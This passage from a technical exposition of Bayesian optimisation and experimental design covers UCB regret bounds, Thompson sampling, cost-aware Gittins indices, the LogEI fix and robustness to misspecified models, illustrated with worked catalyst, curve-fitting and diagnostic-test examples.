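where μ and s are the posterior mean and standard deviation and β is a number that the experimenter sets. In the catalyst example, with √β = 1, A (predicted yield 0.95, standard deviation 0.1) scores 1.05 and B (predicted yield 0, standard deviation 1) scores 1.00, so the chemist tests A. With √β = 2 the scores are 1.15 and 2.00, so she tests B. No loss function tells her which β to use.

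Srinivas and colleagues justify the rule by its *regret*. The regret of one run is f(x*) − f(x), the gap between the highest possible value and the value at the point she chose. The cumulative regret R_T is the sum over T runs. If the best catalyst would yield 1.5 and she uses one that yields 1 for ten runs, her cumulative regret is 5. She never observes this number, because she doesn't know the maximum. A rule has *no regret* if R_T/T tends to zero. This also matters to someone who only wants to find the maximum. The best point she has tried is at least as good as the average one, so it falls short of the maximum by at most R_T/T.

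Their simplest theorem makes these assumptions. There are N candidate points. The function comes from a Gaussian process whose covariance the experimenter knows, with mean zero and variance at most 1 at every point. The noise is independent and Gaussian with known variance σ². She chooses a failure probability δ and in run t sets

β_t = 2 ln( N t² π² / (6δ) )

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every T at once:

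R_T ≤ √( C T β_T γ_T ), with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²)

Here γ_T is the most information, in nats, that any T readings could give about the function.

The proof connects regret to information. This choice of β_t makes the band μ ± √β_t s wide enough to contain the function at all N points in every run, with probability at least 1 − δ. If it does, the top of the band at the chosen point is at least f(x*), because the method chooses the point where the top is highest. The true value there is no lower than the bottom of the band, so the regret of the run is at most the band's width, 2√β_t s. A run can therefore have a large regret only where s is large, and a reading there gives a lot of information, ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²) nats. The total information cannot exceed γ_T, so large regrets must eventually stop.

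The bound is very loose for short experiments, and is not useful for one with twenty runs. Suppose three catalysts have independent yields, each with prior mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise variance is 0.25 and δ = 0.1. After 100 runs, the bound on the average regret is 3.1, but picking a catalyst at random every time would give an average regret of only 0.85. After 10,000 runs, the bound falls to 0.56.

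The UCB bound covers the whole sequence of runs and rules out getting stuck forever at an inferior point. Expected improvement is the best choice when one run is left, but that doesn't show how well it performs over many runs. Another theorem by Srinivas and colleagues applies to any fixed function that is smooth enough for the chosen covariance, even if the function wasn't drawn from the prior. It allows any bounded noise that averages zero whatever came before. An expected utility is an average over the prior, so it gives no guarantee for a particular function. The theorem requires a much larger β, and the experimenter has to know a limit on how rough the function can be.

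How quickly the average regret falls depends on γ_T. For the squared-exponential covariance used in the chemist's temperature problem, γ_T grows only as fast as (ln T)^(d+1), where d is the number of inputs, so the bound on R_T grows slightly faster than √T. Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, reduced this bound to a constant times √(T ln² T) for any d, although the constant can still grow quickly with d. The original proof allows for readings spread over the whole range, whereas the rule soon concentrates them near the maximum. T readings at a single point give just ½ ln(1 + T/σ²) nats. If the readings are exact, the total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the search runs, according to *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (2025).

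People who use the rule seldom set β to the theorem's value. In the three-catalyst example, √β would be 4.4 by the twentieth run, which heavily favours uncertain options. Srinivas and colleagues found that dividing β by five improved the results. They also compared rules for finding the warmest spot in a building, using temperature readings from 46 sensors. UCB and expected improvement performed about equally well, and both beat the other rules.

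### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling* draws a random function from the posterior and measures at its peak, so it picks each point with the posterior probability that the point is the maximum. It needs no β, and runs done at the same time can each use a separate draw.

In the catalyst example, the rule would repeat the current best 58 per cent of the time. Those repeats are wasted if readings are exact and only the final recommendation counts, so the rule, like UCB, is better suited to a bandit problem.

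The guarantee for Thompson sampling follows from an argument in Russo and Van Roy's *Learning to Optimize via Posterior Sampling* (2014). Given the data so far, the chosen point and the true maximum have the same probability distribution. The top of the confidence band therefore has the same average at both points, and the rest of the UCB proof applies to the average regret. *On Improved Regret Bounds In Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Noise* (2024) proves bounds for both UCB and Thompson sampling.

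### What one-step rules lose

One-step rules go wrong, as in the problem of the two coins, when several measurements are useful only together. Suppose the test of catalyst B is very noisy, with a noise variance of 8. The chemist has eight tests left and may recommend any catalyst at the end. One test of B has a knowledge gradient of 0.00013, because a single reading that noisy would almost never change her recommendation. Eight tests of B are worth 0.025 together, nearly 200 times as much. Suppose she also has eight variants of the current best, each with a predicted yield of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.03, which she can test without noise. One of these tests is worth 0.0006, so she would test the variants if she followed the knowledge gradient. All eight variant tests are worth at most 0.005 together, which is at most a fifth of the value of eight tests of B.

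*Thinking inside the box* (2022) reports that expected improvement performs well with exact readings but does worse than more sophisticated rules when readings are noisy or the function has many peaks. Qin, Klabjan and Russo describe it as "widely known to be too greedy" in *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm*.

Approximations to the backward recursion that look a few steps ahead take a lot of computing and have had mixed results. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) compares one of them, multi-step expected improvement, with one-step rules on random functions drawn from the model. With 8 inputs it did about as well as expected improvement and UCB, but with 16 it did clearly worse. With 32 inputs and equal evaluation costs, no method beat random search. A chemist loses something by looking only one step ahead,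 but she may lose more by using a poor approximation to look further.

### When some runs cost more than others

So far every run has had the same price. When prices differ, the usual rule is to divide each run's expected improvement by its cost, but this can work badly. Suppose the chemist has £100. One test costs £100 and is certain to raise her best yield by 1. Another costs £1 and is certain to raise it by 0.02. The cheaper test gives twice as much improvement per pound, so she runs it first and then cannot afford the other, gaining 0.02 instead of 1. If the cheaper test's price and gain shrink in proportion, the gain she could have had becomes an arbitrarily large multiple of the gain she gets. Xie and colleagues credit Astudillo and colleagues with the general result that this rule can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

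The rule also ignores the overall level of costs. If every cost doubles, the ranking stays the same, although some tests may no longer be worth running.

Xie and colleagues take their alternative from a problem in economics called *Pandora's box*, which Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. There are several closed boxes. Each holds a reward with a known distribution, independent of the others, and opening it costs a known amount. At any time you can open another box or stop and keep the best reward found so far. The solution gives each box an index g, defined by

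E[ max( f(x) − g, 0 ) ] = c(x)

The left side is the expected improvement over g, and c(x) is the cost of opening the box. The index is the value of the best reward found so far at which you would be indifferent between opening this box and stopping. The optimal policy is to open the box with the highest index, and to stop once the best reward found is at least as high as every remaining index. This index is a version of the *Gittins index*, a general tool for bandit problems.

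Suppose a test of catalyst A costs 0.01, in units of yield, and a test of B costs 0.05:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 0.020 | 0.083 |
| Improvement per unit of cost | 1.98 | 1.67 |
| Gittins index | 1.04 | 1.26 |

A offers more improvement per unit of cost, but the optimal policy is to test B first. If B yields at least 1.04 she stops, and otherwise she tests A. Her expected gain after costs is 0.0416, compared with 0.0402 if she starts with A and continues optimally. If both costs double, both indices fall below the 1 she already has, so she should test neither.

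Here an acquisition function gives an exact optimal policy without any look-ahead calculation. The result requires independence, but yields at neighbouring temperatures are not independent. Xie and colleagues use the index anyway, recomputing it from the current posterior before every run. They expect the approximation to be best with many input variables, because most points are then far apart and almost independent.

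For someone with a budget instead of a price, they multiply the costs by a number λ, which is larger when the budget is tighter. They prove that some λ gives the optimal policy for independent boxes if the budget has to hold only on average. When λ is small, the index is roughly

μ(x) + s(x) √( 2 ln( s(x) / (λ c(x)) ) )

This has the form of a UCB rule, with the multiplier on s set by the costs. Such a rule is therefore an approximate solution to a decision problem, even though it seemed to depart from expected utility.

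In tests with the same λ throughout, the index matched or beat the other methods on two applied problems, controlling pests (25 inputs) and landing a simulated spacecraft (12 inputs). It did poorly on a third, in which a robot pushes objects (14 inputs). A version of expected improvement did best there.

### A fault in the software

That version was *LogEI*. In *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization* (2023), Ament, Daulton and colleagues showed that some of expected improvement's poor results came from the way computers calculate it.

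To find the point with the highest score, the software usually starts from several points and climbs the slope of the acquisition function. In theory, expected improvement has a slope almost everywhere, but the slope can be too small to use. Where the predicted value is six standard deviations below the best reading, the expected improvement is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ standard deviations. At forty standard deviations below, it is smaller than e^(−800), which is too small for standard double precision to store, so the computer records zero. A search that starts there has no slope to follow. As the best reading rises and the uncertainty shrinks, more of the range becomes flat, and the method eventually amounts to choosing at random.

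Taking the logarithm fixes this. The logarithm peaks in the same place, so in theory the policy is identical. At forty standard deviations it is about −808, an ordinary number with a clear slope. The software has to compute the logarithm directly, without ever producing the tiny number.

Ament and colleagues found that ordinary expected improvement stopped making progress after about 75 observations on an easy problem, a smooth bowl-shaped function with ten inputs, while LogEI kept improving. On Ackley, a standard test function with many peaks, LogEI's advantage grew with the number of inputs. LogEI also matched or beat newer entropy-based rules on most problems. Joint entropy search, one of those rules, did slightly better on Ackley, but it failed on another test function and took nearly 100 times as long to run.

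The fault does not explain every case in which expected improvement lost to a newer rule. LogEI made no significant difference in tuning a classifier with 103 settings or planning a rover's path with 100. Ament and colleagues suggest that few of the settings mattered in the first case and that the model's predictions were poor in the second. But the fault may have contributed to expected improvement's losses in comparisons from before 2023. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) also finds more flat regions as the number of inputs grows, so comparisons with many inputs are the most doubtful.

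### Trials against people and other methods

Shields and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, compared Bayesian optimisation with 50 chemists and engineers. They measured the yield of a palladium-catalysed reaction under all 1,728 combinations of the chosen ligands, bases, solvents, temperatures and concentrations. The participants played an online game in which they chose five experiments at a time and saw the real yields. Their first choices were better than the algorithm's, because the algorithm started at random. By the third batch, the algorithm was ahead on average. Its results also varied less between attempts. The options were fixed beforehand, so the game did not test whether the chemists could think of a new ligand.

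In a public competition in 2020, entrants submitted programs to tune machine-learning models on unseen problems. Each program could try 128 settings, in 16 rounds of eight. In their analysis of the results, *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (2021), Turner and colleagues report that random search would have needed more than 100 times as many trials to match the best entries. Most of the leading programs used Bayesian optimisation, often combined with other methods.

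*BOCoDe* (Yu, Hatterer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. It ranks 31 methods by the best value found on 307 problems, of which 159 come from engineering, 80 come from tuning machine-learning models and 68 are artificial test functions. Each run had 250 evaluations, and there were 25 runs per problem.

No method was best on every type of problem. For problems with one objective and no constraints, the leaders on the artificial functions were BAxUS and TuRBO, two methods that narrow the search. A plain Gaussian process adjusted for many inputs was near the bottom there but came first on both the engineering and the tuning problems. On the engineering problems, however, the average ranks of the six methods differed by at most 0.82, less than the 0.89 needed for statistical significance. The six included UCB, which is built on regret, and LogEI, which is built on expected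 utility, so the trial found no reliable difference between them. Standard rules led early in a run, but TuRBO, which searches a limited region around the best point so far, overtook them later.

Constraints made a larger difference. The methods found a design that met all the constraints in 94 to 100 per cent of runs on artificial problems, but in only 51 to 91 per cent on engineering problems, depending on the method. An engineer who relied on results from the artificial problems would therefore greatly underestimate the risk of ending with no usable design.

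Ranks show which method did better but not by how much. Regret would show that, but calculating it requires knowing the true maximum, as *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) points out. The paper recommends that every trial include at least Sobol sampling, which spreads the points evenly over the range and ignores the results. The 31 methods that Yu and colleagues compared do not include Sobol sampling, so their rankings do not show how much any of them gains over evenly spread points on an engineering problem.

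## What happens when the model is wrong

Every design score, from information gain to expected improvement, is an average over outcomes that the experimenter's model predicts. The model is *misspecified* if no parameter value makes it match the process that generates the data. Its error then affects the predicted results of each design, the choice of which data to collect, and the conclusions drawn from those data through the likelihood. When someone analyses data that others collected at random, the error affects only the conclusions.

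The calculation also tends to give low scores to the readings that could reveal the error. A reading has no expected information gain if every plausible parameter value gives the same prediction for it. But it is a good test of the model, because a surprising outcome would count against all those values at once. The model of Tarek's drug assumes that the body clears it within a day, so a blood sample at 48 hours scores almost nothing. If some of the drug lingers in body fat, that sample would show it.

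### A straight line fitted to a curve

An experimenter fits a straight line, y = β₀ + β₁x, to twelve readings, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. She can take them anywhere between x = −1 and x = 1. The most informative design, which is also the D-optimal one, puts six readings at each end, because readings that are far apart give the most precise estimate of the slope.

Suppose the true relationship is y = x². The readings average about 1 at both ends, so she fits a flat line at height 1. At the centre the true value is 0, so the line is wrong there by ten times the noise, although she reports a standard error of only 0.03. She can't detect the error from her data, because a straight line can pass through any two heights, so the scatter around it is only noise.

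The table compares this design with three others. The information column assumes that the true relationship is a line and that her prior is weak. The last column gives the estimated curvature divided by its standard error when she adds an x² term to the model.

| Where the twelve readings go | Information lost if the line is right (nats) | Height of fitted line if the truth is x² | Average squared error of that line | Curvature, in standard errors |
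|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six at each end | 0 | 1.00 | 0.53 | cannot be estimated |
| Five at each end, two in the middle | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 13 |
| Four at each end, four in the middle | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 16 |
| Spread evenly | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 10 |

Moving two readings to the middle costs about as much information as losing one of the twelve, and it makes the curve unmistakable.

The most informative design can predict worse even when the curvature is too slight to detect. If the truth is cx², spreading the readings evenly gives better predictions on average than taking them all at the two ends once c exceeds about 0.036. Twelve evenly spread readings would estimate c with a standard error of 0.10, so curvature that small would probably go undetected.

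### Three faults, and whether more data repair them

The line is an example of a wrong likelihood. More readings at the ends make her more certain that the height is 1, and readings elsewhere move the line but don't bend it. The remaining error shrinks only if she changes the model.

Small errors in the likelihood do limited harm. *Stability estimates for the expected utility in Bayesian optimal experimental design* considers approximate likelihoods that converge to the true one, as when increasingly accurate substitutes replace a slow simulator. The computed information gain then approaches the true gain at every design, and the chosen designs approach a truly optimal one. Guaranteeing a tenfold smaller error in the gain requires a hundredfold smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence between the approximate and true likelihoods. The theorem does not guarantee convergence when the likelihood error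 stays the same size.

A second kind of fault is a prior that rules out the truth. Suppose the experimenter with the decaying signal considers only rates of 1 and 2 per hour, and the true rate is 3. Under Bayes' rule, a rate with zero prior probability still has zero probability after any amount of data, so readings at 0.7 hours make her increasingly sure that the rate is 2. In this case she can notice the fault, because the average of ten readings will typically be about four standard errors below the value predicted by a rate of 2.

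If she gives the true rate a small probability instead of zero, data can correct the mistake. When the rate is 2 and her prior probability for it is 0.001, three readings at 0.7 hours usually outweigh the prior. But if a wrong answer lowers her utility by 1 and each reading lowers it by 0.05, she calculates that even perfect information would raise her expected utility by only 0.001, so she takes no readings.

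An experimenter can also be wrong about settings she fixes in advance, such as the length scale of a Gaussian process. Suppose a chemist's prior gives yields at temperatures d degrees apart a covariance of e^(−(d/10)²). She has exact readings at 150 and 155 °C, and her model gives the yield at 152.5 °C a standard deviation of 0.09. If the yield really varies over about 2 degrees, so that the covariance is e^(−(d/2)²), her typical error there is 1.06, twelve times as large.

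Further readings correct her predictions near the temperatures she tries, and many noisy readings across the range would generally bring the fitted curve to the true one, though perhaps very slowly. But with the scale fixed, her posterior variance does not depend on the yields she observes, so a rule that favors uncertain temperatures is unlikely to pick one between 150 and 155 °C. Estimating the scale from the data helps only if some readings are close together. Yields measured 30 degrees apart are almost uncorrelated under either scale, so she cannot use them to tell the two scales apart.

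### When adaptive data can be analysed as if the design were fixed

Each design in an adaptive experiment depends on earlier outcomes, which might seem to require a special analysis. Let π be her rule for choosing the next design. The probability of everything she records is the product, over all measurements t, of

p(y_t | θ, ξ_t) × π(ξ_t | earlier designs and outcomes)

The second factor does not contain θ, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. Her posterior is the same as if she had fixed those designs in advance. This is a case of the *likelihood principle*, which holds that the likelihood contains all the evidence that the data provide about θ. The principle also applies to Raiffa's example, where nine failures and one success provide the same evidence whether or not the experimenter planned to stop at the first success.

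The rule for choosing measurements cancels out of the posterior only if it depends on recorded data alone. If a nurse gives lower doses to patients who look ill and does not write down how they looked, the choice of dose is evidence about the patient.

Classical estimates can be biased when earlier results decide whether to keep measuring. If someone tosses a fair coin, stops if it lands tails, and otherwise tosses it once more, the proportion of heads is 0 half the time, ½ a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.375 rather than 0.5. The Bayesian posterior is still correct in the sense that, among coins drawn from the prior that produce a given record, it gives the right proportion of each kind, whatever the stopping rule.

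When the model is false, the formula for the posterior stays the same, but the answer depends on where the experimenter measured, because different designs can have different best-fitting values of θ. If the model were true, one value would give the right predictions at every design, and the choice of designs would affect only how fast she found it. Suppose two experimenters fit a straight line to x² between −1 and 1, one measuring only at the ends and the other evenly across the range. As they collect more data, the first will become certain that the line is flat at height 1, and the second that it is flat at height ⅓.

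An experimenter whose model is wrong can sometimes correct for the resulting error by giving more weight to readings from regions that her design neglected. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, report that such weighting has worked. If the design took no readings in the middle of the range, weighting cannot make up for them.

### How large the bias is

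Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, measured the effect of a wrong model in simulations. The true curve was quadratic, and in each of 1,000 experiments an adaptive design chose 100 readings for their information gain. With a quadratic or cubic model, adaptive design reached the best achievable predictions sooner than random sampling did. With a straight-line model, it ended up with worse predictions than random sampling, and the damage was greater when the true curve was further from a line.

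In a linear model with known noise, the design does not depend on the readings, so misleading readings did not cause this. The same unrepresentative points did more harm when the curve was steeper.

The bias vanished when Sloman and colleagues raised the noise standard deviation in the model from 100 to 1,000. When they kept the designs chosen under the lower noise and used the higher noise only in the analysis, the bias shrank by almost as much, so the improvement came mostly from the analysis. In the twelve-reading example, assuming more noise would leave the fitted line at height 1 and only widen the error bars. Sloman and colleagues scored predictions by the log of the probability they gave to new readings, which penalises a vague wrong prediction less than a confident one. Assuming more noise makes the reported uncertainty more realistic when the original model is wrong. When the original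 model is right, however, assuming ten times the noise means the experimenter needs a hundred times as many readings to report the same precision.

They found the same bias in a simulation of choices between gambles. The simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice, while the experimenter fitted classical expected utility. Adaptive questions again led to worse predictions than random ones.

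Tang and colleagues split the error of a fitted model into parts that help to explain such results. Let f* be the true function, f̄ the best function the model can represent over the range of interest, and f̂ the one she fitted. The average squared error is

E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

No data can reduce the first term. For the line fitted at the two ends, the first term is 0.09 and the second, which better-placed readings could remove, is 0.44. The third term is zero here, as it is for any least-squares line when f̄ is the best line over the same range. In nonlinear models the third term can be positive or negative, so the error in the fit can add to the error in the model or partly offset it.

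### Adding readings that test the model

The simplest remedy is to take two of the twelve readings in the middle of the range. This suits an experimenter who can say how her model might fail, and it loses only 0.09 nats of expected information if the model is right. She can then add an x² term if the readings show curvature. She can also include the term from the start, but this makes her estimate at the centre less precise. With four readings at each of three points, the variance of that estimate is σ²/4, compared with σ²/12 if she assumes a straight line.

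Tang and colleagues automate the choice of such readings. They multiply each candidate's information gain by a factor that falls if adding the candidate would make her chosen points less like the points where she needs predictions. A second factor favours places where a reading would pull the fit towards f̄. After the twelve readings at the ends, the centre is such a place, because the best line, at ⅓, lies between the fitted 1 and the true 0. Because she does not know f̄, they train a substitute for it that fits the existing data but disagrees with f̂. Their guarantee that the method finds the right places requires a limit on how wrong the model is, and she rarely has one.

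The full method, R-IDeA, predicted best in three simulated problems with wrong models. In two of them its points were the least representative of any method's, so representativeness cannot be the main reason for its success. But Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, found that R-IDeA's errors were much larger than those of the other methods in a drug-concentration problem with outliers or the wrong noise distribution. R-IDeA also lagged when the task was to locate two hidden objects and the model was correct.

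### Designing under a second, richer model

An experiment can be designed using one model to predict the outcomes and another to analyse them. *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model* (2019) averages the loss over outcomes from the first, the designer's model. For nonlinear models with an unknown discrepancy, the resulting designs resemble a compromise between the standard Bayesian design and one that spreads points over the whole range.

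*Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree, 2023) extends the idea by allowing the designer's model to give every distinct setting its own unrelated mean. Such a model is useless for learning a relationship, but nobody will fit it, so it only has to be flexible enough to resemble the truth. In an example with 16 runs, three variables and ten coefficients, the D-optimal design repeats no setting. The paper's design leaves six degrees of freedom for estimating the noise from repeated runs, so the estimate doesn't depend on the fitted curve being right. If the fitted model is right, this design is 85 per cent as efficient as the D-optimal one, which is like losing two or three of the 16 runs.

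However, this method would still put all the readings at the ends in the line example. It favors precise estimates of the best-fitting parameters *at the chosen settings*, and the line that best fits the readings at the ends is the flat one at height 1. The method also favors repeated settings, and a design with only two distinct settings, the fewest that can fit a line, has the most repetition. To avoid the flat line, the experimenter has to define her target over the whole range where she needs predictions. Overstall and colleagues trace the line-and-quadratic problem to a 1959 paper by Box and Draper.

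### Planning for the worst case

Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, protect against a wrong prior. They define an *ambiguity set* of all priors within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of the experimenter's own, then choose the design with the highest information gain under the least favourable prior in the set.

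One example has two blood tests for an illness. Test A almost never misses the illness but gives a false alarm in half of healthy patients. Test B is wrong 18.4 per cent of the time, whether or not the patient is ill.

| Probability of illness | Gain from A (nats) | Gain from B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.162 | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| 0.7 | 0.215 | 0.183 |

A doctor whose best guess for the probability is 0.5, but who allows for anything from 0.3 to 0.7, picks B. She gives up nothing if 0.5 is right and 0.03 nats if 0.7 is right.

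A Bayesian might object that uncertainty about a probability averages out to a single probability. If the doctor thinks 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely, her probability of illness is 0.5 and the tests have equal expected utility. Using the worst-case rule therefore reflects an extra aversion to a bad prior. The rule also requires a radius for the ambiguity set, and Go and Isaac doubt that anyone can usually determine one in advance.

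The exact worst case is hard to compute, so the method replaces the gain with a linear approximation that is never too low. In the example, the approximation gives 0.187 for A and 0.216 for B, which preserves their order. The method treats the likelihood as certain, so it cannot help with the curve, because changing the prior over straight lines does not add curves to the model.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, let the likelihood vary too. The experimenter chooses a design, or a random rule for choosing one, and an imaginary opponent then changes the joint distribution of parameters and outcomes within a fixed Kullback–Leibler budget to make the experiment less informative. The solution is a modified information gain with a parameter α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 it is the ordinary gain, and as α falls to 0 the gain from every design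 falls to zero. The matching posterior uses the likelihood raised to the power α:

q(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) p(y | θ)^α

In a linear Gaussian model, this amounts to dividing the noise variance by α in both the design and the analysis. The model has more noise but is still a straight line, so the best design still puts all twelve readings at the two ends.

The method does better against the model faults in its own two tests, which concerned noise. In a regression with heavy-tailed noise, the typical error with optimal designs fell only from 0.257 at α = 1 to 0.247 at the best α. With random designs it fell from 0.68 to 0.46, so most of the benefit came from the cautious updating. In a comparison of two groups whose counts varied more than the model allowed, the error fell from 0.106 to 0.071, but the winning designs put all 100 participants in one group and so collected no data on the other.

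When the model is right, caution increases the error. For an unknown with prior variance 1 and twelve readings with noise variance 1, the ordinary posterior mean has an expected squared error of 0.077. With α = 0.115, one of the better values in the second test, the error is 0.20. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that their designs may be too conservative, and that choosing α as data arrive is an open problem.

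### Updating that discounts surprising readings

*Generalised Bayesian updating* replaces the likelihood with the exponential of a negative loss:

π(θ | y) ∝ π(θ) exp(−ω ℓ_θ(ξ, y))

The number ω sets how strongly the data count. With ω = 1 and the loss −log p(y | θ, ξ), the update is Bayes' rule. Barlas and colleagues mainly use a loss that gives less weight to readings far from a predicted centre. They use the same weighting in the design score, so outcomes that look contaminated also count for less when the experimenter chooses where to measure.

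Barlas and colleagues tested their method on four simulated problems. When the readings contained outliers, it usually beat standard design, and in two problems it also beat choosing data the standard way and using generalised updating only for the analysis. When the noise distribution was slightly wrong, standard design did about as well at locating hidden objects. When the model was right, the new method did about as well as standard design in most problems but worse for drug concentrations, where it learned too slowly. Barlas and colleagues had set the learning rate ω to 0.2 there because half the readings in one scenario would be outliers, which a real experimenter would not know.

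An update built to ignore outliers can make a wrong curve harder to detect. If the experimenter with the flat line at height 1 gets a reading of 0 at the centre, ten noise standard deviations from the prediction, the update would discount the one reading that reveals the curve. She should therefore decide whether she distrusts the readings or the shape of the model before choosing a remedy, and repeat a surprising reading before discounting it.

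### Protecting the final decision

Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, consider the worst case when choosing the final action. The user names a variable whose recorded value may be wrong, such as a patient's cholesterol reading, and a range around that value. The method scores each treatment by its worst predicted outcome within the range, and the experimenter chooses data that are informative about which treatment scores best.

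Suppose one treatment scores 10 if the cholesterol reading is right and 4 if the true value is at the edge of the range, while another scores 8 and 7. The robust choice is the second because its worst score is higher, but it scores 2 points less than the first when the reading is right. If the doctor thought the bad case had a probability below 0.4, the first would have the higher expected utility. The worst-case rule therefore suits a doctor who can name the range but not the probabilities within it.

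In a simulated problem with three treatments, the method led to better outcomes under perturbation than five other ways of choosing data, both on average and in the worst tenth of cases. The outcome model was a Gaussian process and the simulated outcomes also came from Gaussian processes, so the test covered errors in the named variable but not errors in the outcome model itself.
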